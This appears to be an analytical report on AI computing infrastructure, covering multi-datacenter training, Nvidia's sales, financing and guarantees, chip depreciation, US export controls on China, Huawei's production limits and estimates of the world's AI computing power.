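One reason to train across several sites is limited electricity. The Wall Street Journal (2025) reported that Microsoft was spreading its Fairwater network over several sites because one location can supply only so much power. A Microsoft manager said this would let the company grow "without overloading any individual utility grid".

Distance adds a delay that faster equipment cannot remove. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in fiber, and the Atlanta and Wisconsin sites are roughly 1,070 kilometres apart, so a signal takes at least 5 milliseconds each way. If the sites split each layer of a 100-layer model between them and exchanged data twice per layer, this delay would add about a second to every pass through the model. Labs therefore keep each copy of the model at one site and exchange only the averaged changes after each step.

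For the 400-billion-parameter model, each of two sites would send the other 800 gigabytes per step. The bandwidth needed depends on the length of the step:

One step every 4 seconds: 800 ÷ 4 = 200 gigabytes per second, or 1.6 terabits per second

One step every 0.5 seconds: 12.8 terabits per second

A modern pair of long-distance fibers can carry 20 terabits per second or more, so a company with its own fiber can get the bandwidth, though it is expensive. The 5-millisecond delay is small compared with either step time.

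Sites with slower connections can exchange data less often. In Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, each site trains separately for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes. If each step takes 4 seconds and the sites combine changes every 500 steps, average traffic falls to about 3 gigabits per second. However, the sites' copies of the model may drift apart and learn less from the same data. In 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect used a version of this method to train a 10-billion-parameter model, far smaller than the leading ones, on computers on three continents.

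Google has the longest record of training large models across data centers. It trained Gemini Ultra in 2023 across several data centers that exchanged results at every step, and SemiAnalysis called the company the "master of multi-datacenter-training" in a passage quoted in OODA Loop's *xAI's Colossus 2*. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had also trained GPT-4.5 across several data centers. Neither company gave the distances between the buildings, which may have been close together. This could explain why Epoch AI wrote in June 2026 that clusters made of several campuses were still uncommon and that companies had demonstrated them only below frontier scale.

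The evidence for newer projects is weaker. Microsoft has connected Atlanta to Wisconsin and to older clusters, but this alone does not show that it has trained a large model across them. Amazon's Project Rainier has chips in three states, and Albergotti (2025) reported in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* that Claude was running on a million of them. Much of that work may have been inference, which does not require the sites to exchange results.

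Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites. Copies of the model at many sites attempt tasks and send their answers to a central cluster, which uses the scored answers to update the parameters. With 8-bit parameters, sending a new version of the 400-billion-parameter model to another site every five minutes takes only about 11 gigabits per second. As labs do more reinforcement learning, a single model can use more chips than any one site holds.

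## Who buys the systems and how they are paid for

The five largest North American cloud companies buy most of the GB200 and GB300 racks, but their share is falling. TrendForce estimates that they made about 70% of purchases in 2025 and will make about 60% in 2026. CoreWeave and Elon Musk's companies account for much of the change. The five companies' share of all AI computing power may differ, because Google and Amazon also use chips they design themselves.

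Nvidia's data center revenue shows a similar split. Hyperscalers provided $49 billion, or 55%, of it in the quarter ended July 2026, according to Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). The other $40 billion came from neoclouds, AI companies, other businesses and national projects. Revenue from this second group grew 25% in one quarter, compared with 13% for hyperscalers. Nvidia expected the neoclouds to have 8 gigawatts installed by the end of 2026, up from about 3 a year earlier.

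Colette Kress expected customers other than hyperscalers to provide about half of the data center business, which Fortune (2026) described as a rebuttal to talk of an AI bubble. But Kress also said that hyperscalers rent capacity from neoclouds to supplement their own, so part of the $40 billion still depends on the same few companies.

### How scarce racks are shared out

In August 2026, customers' forecasts implied that Nvidia's revenue would double in its next fiscal year, but Nvidia expected to have only enough supply to grow about 70%. It could therefore meet about 85% of demand (1.7 ÷ 2). Shilov reports that Nvidia has since raised its forecast.

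Nvidia says that it charges everyone the same price and favors buyers with money and a finished data center, so a customer can't outbid the others. Large buyers reserve supply years ahead. Amazon's cloud business agreed to deploy 2 million more GPUs over the eight quarters to July 2028. Some buyers with strong credit ratings get more time to pay for large orders that ship over several quarters. A young neocloud is at a disadvantage because lenders usually want it to have a long lease from a reliable tenant before they will finance the building.

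### What a gigawatt costs

On the August call, Jensen Huang put the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data center at about $60 billion, up from about $30 billion five years earlier. Nvidia also gave its own possible revenue per gigawatt for each generation:

| Generation | Nvidia's equipment | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | $18 billion | about $12 billion | about $30 billion |
| Blackwell | $25 billion | – | – |
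| Vera Rubin | $40 billion | about $20 billion | about $60 billion |

"Everything else" includes land, buildings, electrical equipment, cooling and other companies' hardware. Nvidia's part includes networking. In the cost shares IFP used for a B300 cluster, networking was about a fifth of the combined cost of servers and networking, which would be about $8 billion of the $40 billion.

Early plans for an OpenAI campus in Ohio suggest the same total with a different split. *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the 10-gigawatt project might need a $250 billion guarantee and $350 billion of chip financing. If these sums covered the whole cost, each gigawatt would cost $25 billion for the site and $35 billion for the chips.

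Rack prices give a much lower figure. A gigawatt of facility power supports about 3,250 Vera Rubin racks at TrendForce's 225 kilowatts each, and at $6 million to $8 million per rack they would cost $20 billion to $26 billion. Most of the difference probably comes from three assumptions:

- **Type of power.** TrendForce says OpenAI will lease 8 gigawatts of IT power in Ohio. If this is the same project as the 10 gigawatts in the earlier reports, its cost is $60 billion per gigawatt of facility power but $75 billion per gigawatt of IT power.
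- **Power per rack.** Nvidia expects 4.25 gigawatts of the Ohio site to hold about 1.5 million GPUs, or roughly 4,900 racks per gigawatt. That many racks would cost $29 billion to $39 billion.
- **Products included.** Nvidia's $40 billion is the most it hopes to sell, including Groq chips for very fast text generation. Huang expects the vast majority of data centers to use only Vera Rubin racks.

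Electricity adds little to these sums. Using a gigawatt all year takes 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $610 million at 7 cents each, or 1% of the price of the site. The $20 billion to $25 billion for the site includes power equipment.

### Capital spending overtakes cash flow

Kress said that analysts and companies expected the five largest hyperscalers to spend nearly $800 billion on capital investments in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027.

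The supplier quoting these forecasts has an interest in high spending, and the forecasts cover more than AI. TrendForce estimates that five cloud companies will add 18 gigawatts of server power in 2026, which would put the forecast spending at about $44 billion per gigawatt. That is plausible for a year in which most new racks are GB300s.

In June 2026, Epoch AI extended recent trends to project that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in, in the third quarter of the year. The combined total can hide large differences between the five companies. The financial pressure will grow in 2027 if the spending forecasts are right. If cash flow equalled spending at $800 billion in 2026 and then grew 30%, the companies would still need another $260 billion in 2027 from borrowing, share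 sales or savings, before paying any dividends.

The AI labs have less cash of their own. Kress said they were growing faster than their balance sheets and credit could support. But in August, after studying Anthropic's expansion, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing power. Both can be true because suppliers and cloud companies with strong credit now back the labs financially.

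### Nvidia's promises to its suppliers

Nvidia had about $390 billion in supply commitments in November 2026, according to Schilling's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn*. Shilov puts its combined commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. The other $150 billion is probably mostly guarantees, which could reach $118 billion, and agreements to rent cloud computing, which GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings* put at $29 billion in August.

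Nvidia's supply commitments stood at $279 billion in August, mainly because of long-term contracts with the memory makers Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, according to 정 (2026), in *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달"*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* put the memory purchases at up to $160 billion, or 57% of that total.

Nvidia also pays for some of its suppliers' expansion, though little of this money will relieve the shortage in 2027. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Expands Commitments With Supply Chain Partners to Support AI Infrastructure Buildout*, a copy of a November press release, describes agreements worth nearly $3 billion with the packaging company Amkor, including prepayments. Nvidia is also putting billions into packaging lines at SPIL in Taiwan, which will add capacity by mid-2029. The substrate maker Kinsus plans to more than triple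 its capacity for Nvidia by the third quarter of 2028.

Nvidia has promised to buy $390 billion of supplies, which is a lot even for a company whose revenue should be about $420 billion in the fiscal year ending January 2027. If revenue grew 70% the following year with a gross margin of 72.5%, Nvidia's products would cost about $200 billion to make that year, and the supplies would last roughly two years at that rate. If sales stayed at the current level, they would last more than three years.

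Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* argues that these purchases leave rivals without enough manufacturing capacity. This gives Nvidia an advantage during a shortage, but the purchases would become a burden if supply exceeded demand. The article also cites a report that Huang had begun to doubt the strategy before leaving the company.

### Guarantees for the labs' data centers

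The Ohio campus, called PORTS-Pike, is at the former Portsmouth uranium enrichment site in Piketon. SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will develop, own and operate it, and OpenAI will lease it. Nvidia will be the only supplier of AI computing. *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026) reports that Nvidia first considered a financing guarantee of up to $250 billion but cut it to less than $120 billion. The signed agreement covers the first 4.25 gigawatts and caps Nvidia's payments at $105 billion.

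*Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) explains that Nvidia is guaranteeing the value of the data centers, not OpenAI's rent. In a typical guarantee of this kind, the guarantor pays the difference if a property is worth less than an agreed amount at the end of a lease. For example, if the agreed value were $50 billion and the buildings were worth $30 billion, Nvidia would owe $20 billion. A missed rent payment would not by itself trigger a payment from Nvidia. But if OpenAI left and nobody else wanted the site, the buildings would lose value, so Nvidia still carries part of the risk that OpenAI fails.

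The guarantees take effect gradually as construction advances, and Nvidia had paid nothing under them by 25 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). Nvidia's guarantees for all its partners total at most $118 billion, which is less than two quarters of profit at its latest rate of $65.3 billion per quarter.

Google has taken a more direct risk on Anthropic. TrendForce reports that Google has guaranteed up to $44 billion of lease payments for data centers that Anthropic uses. In return, Google can take stakes of about 20% in the related data center and power projects, and it secures a major customer for its TPUs. Broadcom has promised to buy back TPUs that can't be sold and to cover differences in price.

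Nvidia offers neoclouds a minimum income on part of a new site and takes a share of any revenue above that minimum. Suppose Nvidia guarantees $200 million a year. If customers pay $150 million, Nvidia owes the other $50 million, and if they pay $300 million, Nvidia receives part of the extra $100 million. The guarantee helps the neocloud borrow without leasing the whole site to one tenant.

### Who loses if demand falls

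These contracts move the risk between companies but do not remove it:

| Company | What it could lose |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | Money spent on unneeded supplies, payments under guarantees, and the value of its stakes in customers |
| Memory and packaging makers | Income from new plants, beyond what deposits and binding contracts cover |
| Hyperscalers | The value of chips and buildings they own, and rent on sites they have leased |
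| Neoclouds and their lenders | Rental income needed to repay debt |
| Google and Broadcom | Lease payments for Anthropic and the cost of unsold TPUs |

Nvidia says its risk is limited because another customer can use the same chips. This is a good argument if one lab fails while the others are still short of computing power, but a much weaker one if demand falls everywhere, because Nvidia's sales would drop just as its guarantees came due and its stakes lost value.

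### How long a chip keeps its value

A company spreads the cost of a chip over the years it expects to use it, a practice called depreciation. In 2025 Alphabet depreciated its servers over six years and Meta over five and a half, while Amazon cut its estimate of the useful life of some servers from six years to five. In November of that year, the investor Michael Burry argued that the true life was two to three years and that hyperscalers were therefore overstating their profits.

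Depreciating $40 billion of equipment over three years instead of six doubles the annual expense from $6.7 billion to $13.3 billion. On the six-year schedule, the equipment's book value after two years is still $26.7 billion. If computing time loses 70–80% of its value in that period, as in the analysis that Lockwood cites, the equipment might be worth only $8 billion to $12 billion.

Rents for the H100, a chip announced in 2022, have risen in 2026, which contradicts such a rapid decline, at least for now. An old chip is also cheap to keep running. An H200, which draws about as much power as an H100, uses at most 1.8 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling, so its electricity costs about 12 cents an hour at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. The owner can cover that cost even after a very large fall in rent.

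Power shortages give operators more reason to replace chips early. With the same electricity, Vera Rubin has about 3.6 times the rated 8-bit speed of an H200 server, so an operator that cannot get more power may replace chips that still work. The gain in training is probably smaller, perhaps 1.4 to 2 times, judging by MLPerf and the chips' ratings. Vera Rubin also offers no more training per dollar than the GB300, which helps older chips keep their value for training.

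A useful life of five or six years looks reasonable while chips are scarce, but today's rental prices are weak evidence of what a five-year-old chip will earn after the shortage ends.

### Whether circular financing inflates demand

Critics call Nvidia's arrangements circular because its money can return to it as revenue. Nvidia invests in a lab, the lab uses the money to rent computing power from a cloud company, and the cloud company spends the rent on Nvidia's systems. Nvidia had invested nearly $50 billion in frontier labs by August 2026 and was working with six investment firms to raise over $500 billion more from others. Tunguz (2026), an investor who blogs about technology companies, counts $101 billion of equity, including neoclouds and other start-ups.

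The investments also affect Nvidia's profits. The Next Web reports that gains on shares added $7.77 billion in the quarter ended July 2026, partly because Nvidia's stakes in its own customers rose in value.

Tunguz adds that customers were taking 60 days to pay, up from 45, and owed Nvidia $63 billion. This is weaker evidence of artificial demand. The extra 15 days correspond to about $16 billion of sales, and Nvidia attributes the change to large orders from customers with strong credit.

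Nvidia replies that the demand is real because its chips are busy. Huang said in November 2025 that "cloud GPUs are sold out", and Kress said the following August that Nvidia's systems were "fully utilized across every cloud we serve". Rising rents for old chips support them. Kress also expected the labs that Nvidia supports financially to provide only about a quarter of its business in the next fiscal year. Without any of that revenue, its forecast of 70% growth would fall to about 28%:

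1.7 × 0.75 ≈ 1.28

This probably understates Nvidia's dependence on AI labs, because hyperscalers also buy chips to serve the labs. In 2025, for example, OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft.

Data centers can be full even if AI users aren't covering the cost of the computing power. By Nvidia's figures, venture capital firms invested more than $400 billion in AI in the first half of 2026, and about 70% of such funding goes to computing. That is at least $280 billion, compared with Nvidia's data center revenue of $164 billion in the two quarters to July. Start-ups will spend the money over several years, and not all of it on Nvidia's chips, but it could still be supporting a large part of current demand.

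While supply is short, Nvidia's support for the labs probably has little effect on how many systems it sells, because other buyers would take most of them. The support mainly helps the labs get a larger share. The danger is greater from 2028 onward, when the new factories and data centers open and the labs will need enough revenue from their own customers to keep those facilities in use.

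## Export controls and the supply of chips in China

US export controls bar Nvidia from selling GB200, GB300 and Vera Rubin racks to China, and in November 2026 the company said it had stopped shipping older AI chips there too. The controls also prevent Huawei, China's leading chip designer, from using TSMC's factories or obtaining foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). China has abundant electricity for data centers but far too few chips to fill them.

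### The rules since 2022

For export purposes, the US Commerce Department scores a chip by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. The H100 scores 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800.

| Date | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence needed for chips that score 4,800 or more and have links of at least 600 gigabytes per second | Nvidia sells the A800 and H800, with slower links |
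| October 2023 | Link test dropped, limits on speed per unit of chip area added | Nvidia designs the H20, with about 15% of the H100's speed |
| December 2024 | Controls on HBM, covering every type then in production | Chinese companies stockpile HBM before the deadline |
| April 2025 | Licence needed for the H20 | H20 sales to China stop |
| July 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | China restricts imports of the chip |
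| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for chips that score under 21,000 and have less than 6.5 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth | The H200 qualifies |

The H200 has the same score as the H100, while a GPU in a GB200 rack scores 40,000. President Trump had already refused to let China buy even a reduced version of Blackwell. According to IFP, the H200 rule also requires officials to refuse a licence if the order would divert supply from US customers.

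Becher (2025) reports in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the US reversed its ban on H20 sales to China after three months. By then, Nvidia had sold China almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equivalent to only about 220,000 H100s in computing power.

### Approved but mostly not delivered

The United States approved far more H200s than China received. Officials licensed more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, but the records mark them "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had pressed his staff to approve sales faster (The Information, *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). Yet in July he told Congress that very few H200s had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says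 Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026).

Much of the remaining delay was on the Chinese side. In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent. US licences were understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland.

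Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ended October 2026. On 17 November Colette Kress said Nvidia's forecasts no longer included any such sales, and the shipments have stopped (Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026)). The United States had issued new export rules the day before, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). As of early December, Nvidia had disclosed no ongoing legal deliveries of AI chips to China.

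*WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report of about 600,000 H200s in storage in Hong Kong. That figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $20,000 to $30,000 per H200, $2.4 billion buys 80,000 to 120,000 chips, while 600,000 would cost at least $12 billion. Either the reported number is too high or Nvidia had not yet booked most of the chips as sold.

### Making chips without TSMC

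SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, cannot buy EUV machines, so it prints fine patterns with older deep ultraviolet machines by exposing the same layer several times. This takes longer and creates more chances for error. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process Nvidia uses for Rubin.

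Huawei has adapted its chips to this process. Its main chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two dies of about 665 square millimetres, and many of them reportedly came from TSMC despite the controls. The new Ascend 950, which depends much more on SMIC, has two dies of about 400 square millimetres. SMIC does not publish its yields, but suppose 40% of the larger dies work. The same density of defects would then leave 58% of the smaller ones working, and a wafer would produce:

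910C: 77 dies × 0.40 ÷ 2 ≈ 15 chips

950: 137 dies × 0.58 ÷ 2 ≈ 40 chips

However, each 950 is slower than a 910C. The 950 has about half the 8-bit speed of an H100, while the 910C counts as 0.76 H100e. In this example, a wafer of 950s would still provide about 1.7 times as much computing power as a wafer of 910Cs.

### Why memory limits output

Huawei will produce about 25 times less computing power than Nvidia in 2026, according to Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*. The full study behind this figure adds up how many chips each source of memory can support:

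| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | LPDDR, a slower and cheaper type of DRAM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled earlier | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Newly smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

These 1.5 million chips amount to about 880,000 H100 equivalents, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. Half of the 1.5 million have no HBM. Huawei sells the 950PR for prefill, which needs less memory bandwidth than decode.

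The stockpile of foreign HBM once held more than 10 million stacks, but Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend mainly on CXMT, China's largest memory maker, whose HBM is about two generations behind the best. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Even so, Huawei's output of chips with Chinese HBM would reach only about 1 million H100e in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output.

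Memory explains less of the gap over time. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from Chinese makers, and its chips do 2.7 times as much computing per gigabyte:

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

By 2028, slower chips would limit Huawei almost as much as scarce memory would. This forecast depends heavily on how quickly CXMT improves, and it may understate Huawei's capacity for inference. Measured by memory bandwidth, Huawei's output of chips with Chinese HBM would rise from 1.4% of Nvidia's output in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028.

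### One Ascend system against an NVL72

Huawei makes up for slower chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, with optical links between the racks. The power figure below assumes 1,500 watts per chip, derived from Epoch AI's estimates for Huawei's data center at Horinger.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 384 | 72 |
| Racks | 16 | 1 |
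| Peak 8-bit speed (H100e) | about 290 | about 180 |
| Memory (TB) | 49 | 13.4 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | about 1,230 | 576 |
| Link speed per chip, each direction (TB/s) | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| IT power (kW) | about 580 | about 150 |

The Huawei system is 1.6 times as fast as the Nvidia rack but draws almost four times as much power. The higher power draw matters less in China than it would in Virginia, because China is shorter of chips than of power. The Huawei system's large memory should also suit big mixture-of-experts models.

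Software is a bigger problem. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI lab, tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but returned to Nvidia's after Huawei's engineers could not complete a training run. Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, links up to 8,192 chips, but its network cannot carry full traffic between all of them at once. Performance will therefore depend even more on software that keeps most traffic between neighbouring chips.

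### The Horinger data center

Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI sites in China. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the site's power from its cooling equipment. They judged that three buildings were running, partly because moving fans left coloured traces in satellite images. To identify the chips, they assumed that Huawei installs them four months after sale. They estimated that the site had about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

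Horinger had about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 in November. Its share has since fallen to 5.5% because Colossus 2 has grown, but a fourth Horinger building should bring it back to 7% if it opens in late December as expected. Only two of the other Chinese sites that Cottier and Bye examined were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

Huawei's Horinger site is also growing slowly. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects 141,000 H100 equivalents there in early 2028, after a building for Ascend 950s opens. Earlier buildings took about two years from the start of shell construction to full operation, while SpaceXAI finished one at Colossus 2 in about five months.

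### How much computing power China has

Since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China made itself, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The estimate relies on customs records, which work well because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. The US share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to 何's *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (2026). China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, so its average chip is about half as fast as the average elsewhere.

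Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by then, with a median of 660,000. Adding the median, which is about 3% of the world total, would raise China's share to roughly 8%.

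The smuggling estimate combines two calculations. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which describe about 282,000 H100e of diverted or missing chips. It discounts these for false allegations and failed shipments, then scales up for undetected cases, assuming investigators find about a quarter of all smuggling. Its median is 530,000 H100e. The second multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the chips each sells, then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. Its median is 700,000 H100e.

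The evidence is weaker than the two similar medians suggest. Nearly 90% of the 282,000 comes from two cases. In one, US prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The study's detection rate is also largely a guess, ranging from 10% to 80%.

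Trade statistics offer some support for Epoch AI's estimate. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e, over a quarter of the median estimate. An earlier estimate by the think tank CNAS (2025), about 140,000 chips in 2024, is close to Epoch AI's 169,000 for that year. The two estimates are not independent, because Epoch AI borrowed part of CNAS's method.

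Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, which US rules generally permit. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (Авдеев, 2026) cites a forecast that renting will give them about 1 million H100e in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If so, China will get more computing power from foreign clouds in 2026 than from Huawei's entire output for the year.

### The GB300 rack in Shanghai

On 27 November 2026, Bloomberg reported that Chinese loan filings listed a GB300 NVL72 rack at a Shanghai data center linked to Megaspeed. Its reporters traced the rack's serial number to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte through a public warranty database. Gigabyte replied three days later that the rack was a sample it had shipped to a Malaysian customer in late 2025 with the required licence.

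Gigabyte's reply, even if true, does not explain how a rack weighing more than 1.5 tonnes got from Malaysia to Shanghai. According to Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026), Gigabyte has not published the licence or named the customer. Bloomberg said it had no evidence that Megaspeed shipped Nvidia equipment to the site, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

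The rack reportedly secured a loan of $14 million, although such racks normally cost $3 million to $4 million. The loan may have had other collateral, or the figure may be wrong, since it comes from a single secondary report. One rack adds very little to China's computing power, but if the filings are accurate, it shows that smugglers can move complete liquid-cooled racks as well as ordinary servers. The United States has since limited shipments of advanced AI chips to four Southeast Asian countries, and Gigabyte says it will check its customers' ownership.

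### Whether selling older chips slows China's own industry

Jensen Huang argued for years that the United States should not give up the Chinese market. On this view, a ban forces Chinese companies to buy local chips, and their money and experience help Huawei improve. Chinese labs that have to use Ascend chips will also find faults in Huawei's software and help fix them. After H20 sales stopped, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the largest source of new AI computing power in China. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* notes that Nvidia sold no H20s there in the quarter ended July 2025, and cites a Huawei executive's claim that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the US controls.

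IFP replies that factories and memory limit Chinese production, so imported chips would add to local ones instead of replacing them. It also expects Beijing to protect demand for Chinese chips whatever the United States does. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) supports IFP's argument, reporting that Huawei put off selling its AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand at home.

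H200 sales could greatly increase China's computing power. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the US think tank the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), estimates that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. IFP calculated that without exports or smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much of the computing power made in 2026 as China. Unlimited H200 sales could cut that to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. Actual sales were far smaller. The $2.4 billion of Hopper products sold probably added about 100,000 H100e, equal to a ninth of Huawei's output for the year.

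China's own import restrictions are the best evidence for Huang's argument, because Beijing would have little reason to block chips its companies want unless it thought they would weaken local suppliers. But the restrictions also make his policy hard to carry out, since Nvidia cannot keep Chinese developers dependent on chips that their government blocks.

IFP has the stronger case for 2026 and 2027. Huawei can sell everything it makes, so losing some customers to Nvidia would barely reduce its output. By 2028, if CXMT has expanded as planned, Huawei will have more chips to sell and will need customers willing to adapt their software to them. Competition from Nvidia could then slow Huawei more. The United States could also sell finished chips while keeping its controls on HBM and manufacturing equipment, which limit Chinese production much more directly.

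## How much AI computing power exists and how fast it grows

The world's AI chips had a combined computing power of roughly 40 to 45 million H100-equivalents (H100e) in October 2026. The computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Researchers estimate both numbers from revenue and prices, because chip companies rarely disclose how many AI chips they sell.

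### Counting Nvidia's GPUs from its revenue

Epoch AI starts from the computing revenue that Nvidia reports each quarter, which leaves out networking equipment. It takes off 1–5% for software and cloud services and uses comments from Nvidia's earnings calls to divide the rest among chip models. It then divides each model's revenue by an average price:

GPUs sold = computing revenue × hardware share × model's share ÷ average price

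In the quarter ended October 2025, Nvidia's computing revenue was about $43 billion. If 97% of it came from hardware, that leaves $41.7 billion. Hopper chips brought in about $1.9 billion of this, and the GB300 accounted for two-thirds of the rest:

GB300: $26.5 billion ÷ $43,000 ≈ 616,000 GPUs

GB200: $13.3 billion ÷ $37,000 ≈ 359,000 GPUs

H100 and H200: $1.9 billion ÷ $25,600 ≈ 74,000 GPUs

Nvidia therefore sold about 1.05 million GPUs that quarter, with 2.5 million H100e of computing power. This estimate depends heavily on the prices used, which are midpoints of wide ranges. Across the GB300's price range, the same GB300 revenue corresponds to between 540,000 and 700,000 GPUs.

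### What a GPU and a rack cost

Epoch AI puts the average price at $33,000 to $42,000 per GPU in a GB200 system and $38,000 to $49,000 in a GB300 system. Nvidia publishes no price list, so these ranges are based on several kinds of evidence. SemiAnalysis estimated that a GB200 NVL72 rack cost $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU, while HSBC estimated $2.6 million, or $36,000 per GPU. Nvidia's computing revenue per GPU is lower than the rack price per GPU because part of the rack price counts as networking revenue and other companies supply some of the parts. Epoch AI narrowed the likely GB200 range to $35,000 to $40,000, then widened it slightly to allow for error.

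The GB300 estimate adds 10–20% to the GB200 price. HSBC estimated $3 million for a GB300 rack, 15% more than for a GB200 rack. The cost of the extra memory suggests a similar increase. Each GPU has about 100 gigabytes more, which costs Nvidia $1,500 at $15 per gigabyte and adds $6,000 to the price at a 75% gross margin. Apple reportedly paid $3.7 million to $4 million per GB300 rack, but it buys far fewer than a hyperscaler and probably has less bargaining power.

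The table compares these prices with those of other chips, using Epoch AI's estimates and, for AMD, the price in its chip sales data. The last column shows the midpoint of each price range divided by the chip's rated 8-bit speed.

| Chip | Price per chip | Price per H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 (2025) | $22,000–30,000 | $25,600 |
| Nvidia GB200 | $33,000–42,000 | $14,700 |
| Nvidia GB300 | $38,000–49,000 | $17,000 |
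| AMD MI355X | about $27,500 | $10,800 |
| Google TPU v6e | $3,400–5,000 | $4,400 |
| Google TPU v7 | $9,800–14,700 | $5,100 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | about $4,000 | $5,900 |

The prices for Google's and Amazon's chips are what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners. An outside buyer would pay more, so the table overstates their price advantage over Nvidia. The GB300 costs more per H100e than the GB200 because its improvements are in memory and 4-bit speed, which the H100e measure doesn't count.

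Whole racks cost more per H100e because they include networking. A GB300 rack at $3 million to $4 million costs about $17,000 to $22,000 per H100e. A Vera Rubin rack at twice the price would cost about $9,000 to $13,000 per H100e.

### Testing the count against Nvidia's own figure

Jensen Huang said in late 2025 that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and 6 million Blackwell dies, or 3 million Blackwell GPUs at two dies each, excluding sales to China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells (5.1 million dies) through October 2025. The Hopper figures roughly agree, but the Blackwell estimate is 15% below Huang's, more than rounding can explain.

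Epoch AI may have assigned some Blackwell revenue to Hopper. Its Hopper count is 300,000 too high, and at about $28,000 each, those chips account for $8.4 billion in revenue. That would pay for roughly 215,000 Blackwell GPUs, a little less than half the gap. However, Nvidia has been fairly specific about how its 2025 revenue divides between the generations, so such a large mistake is unlikely.

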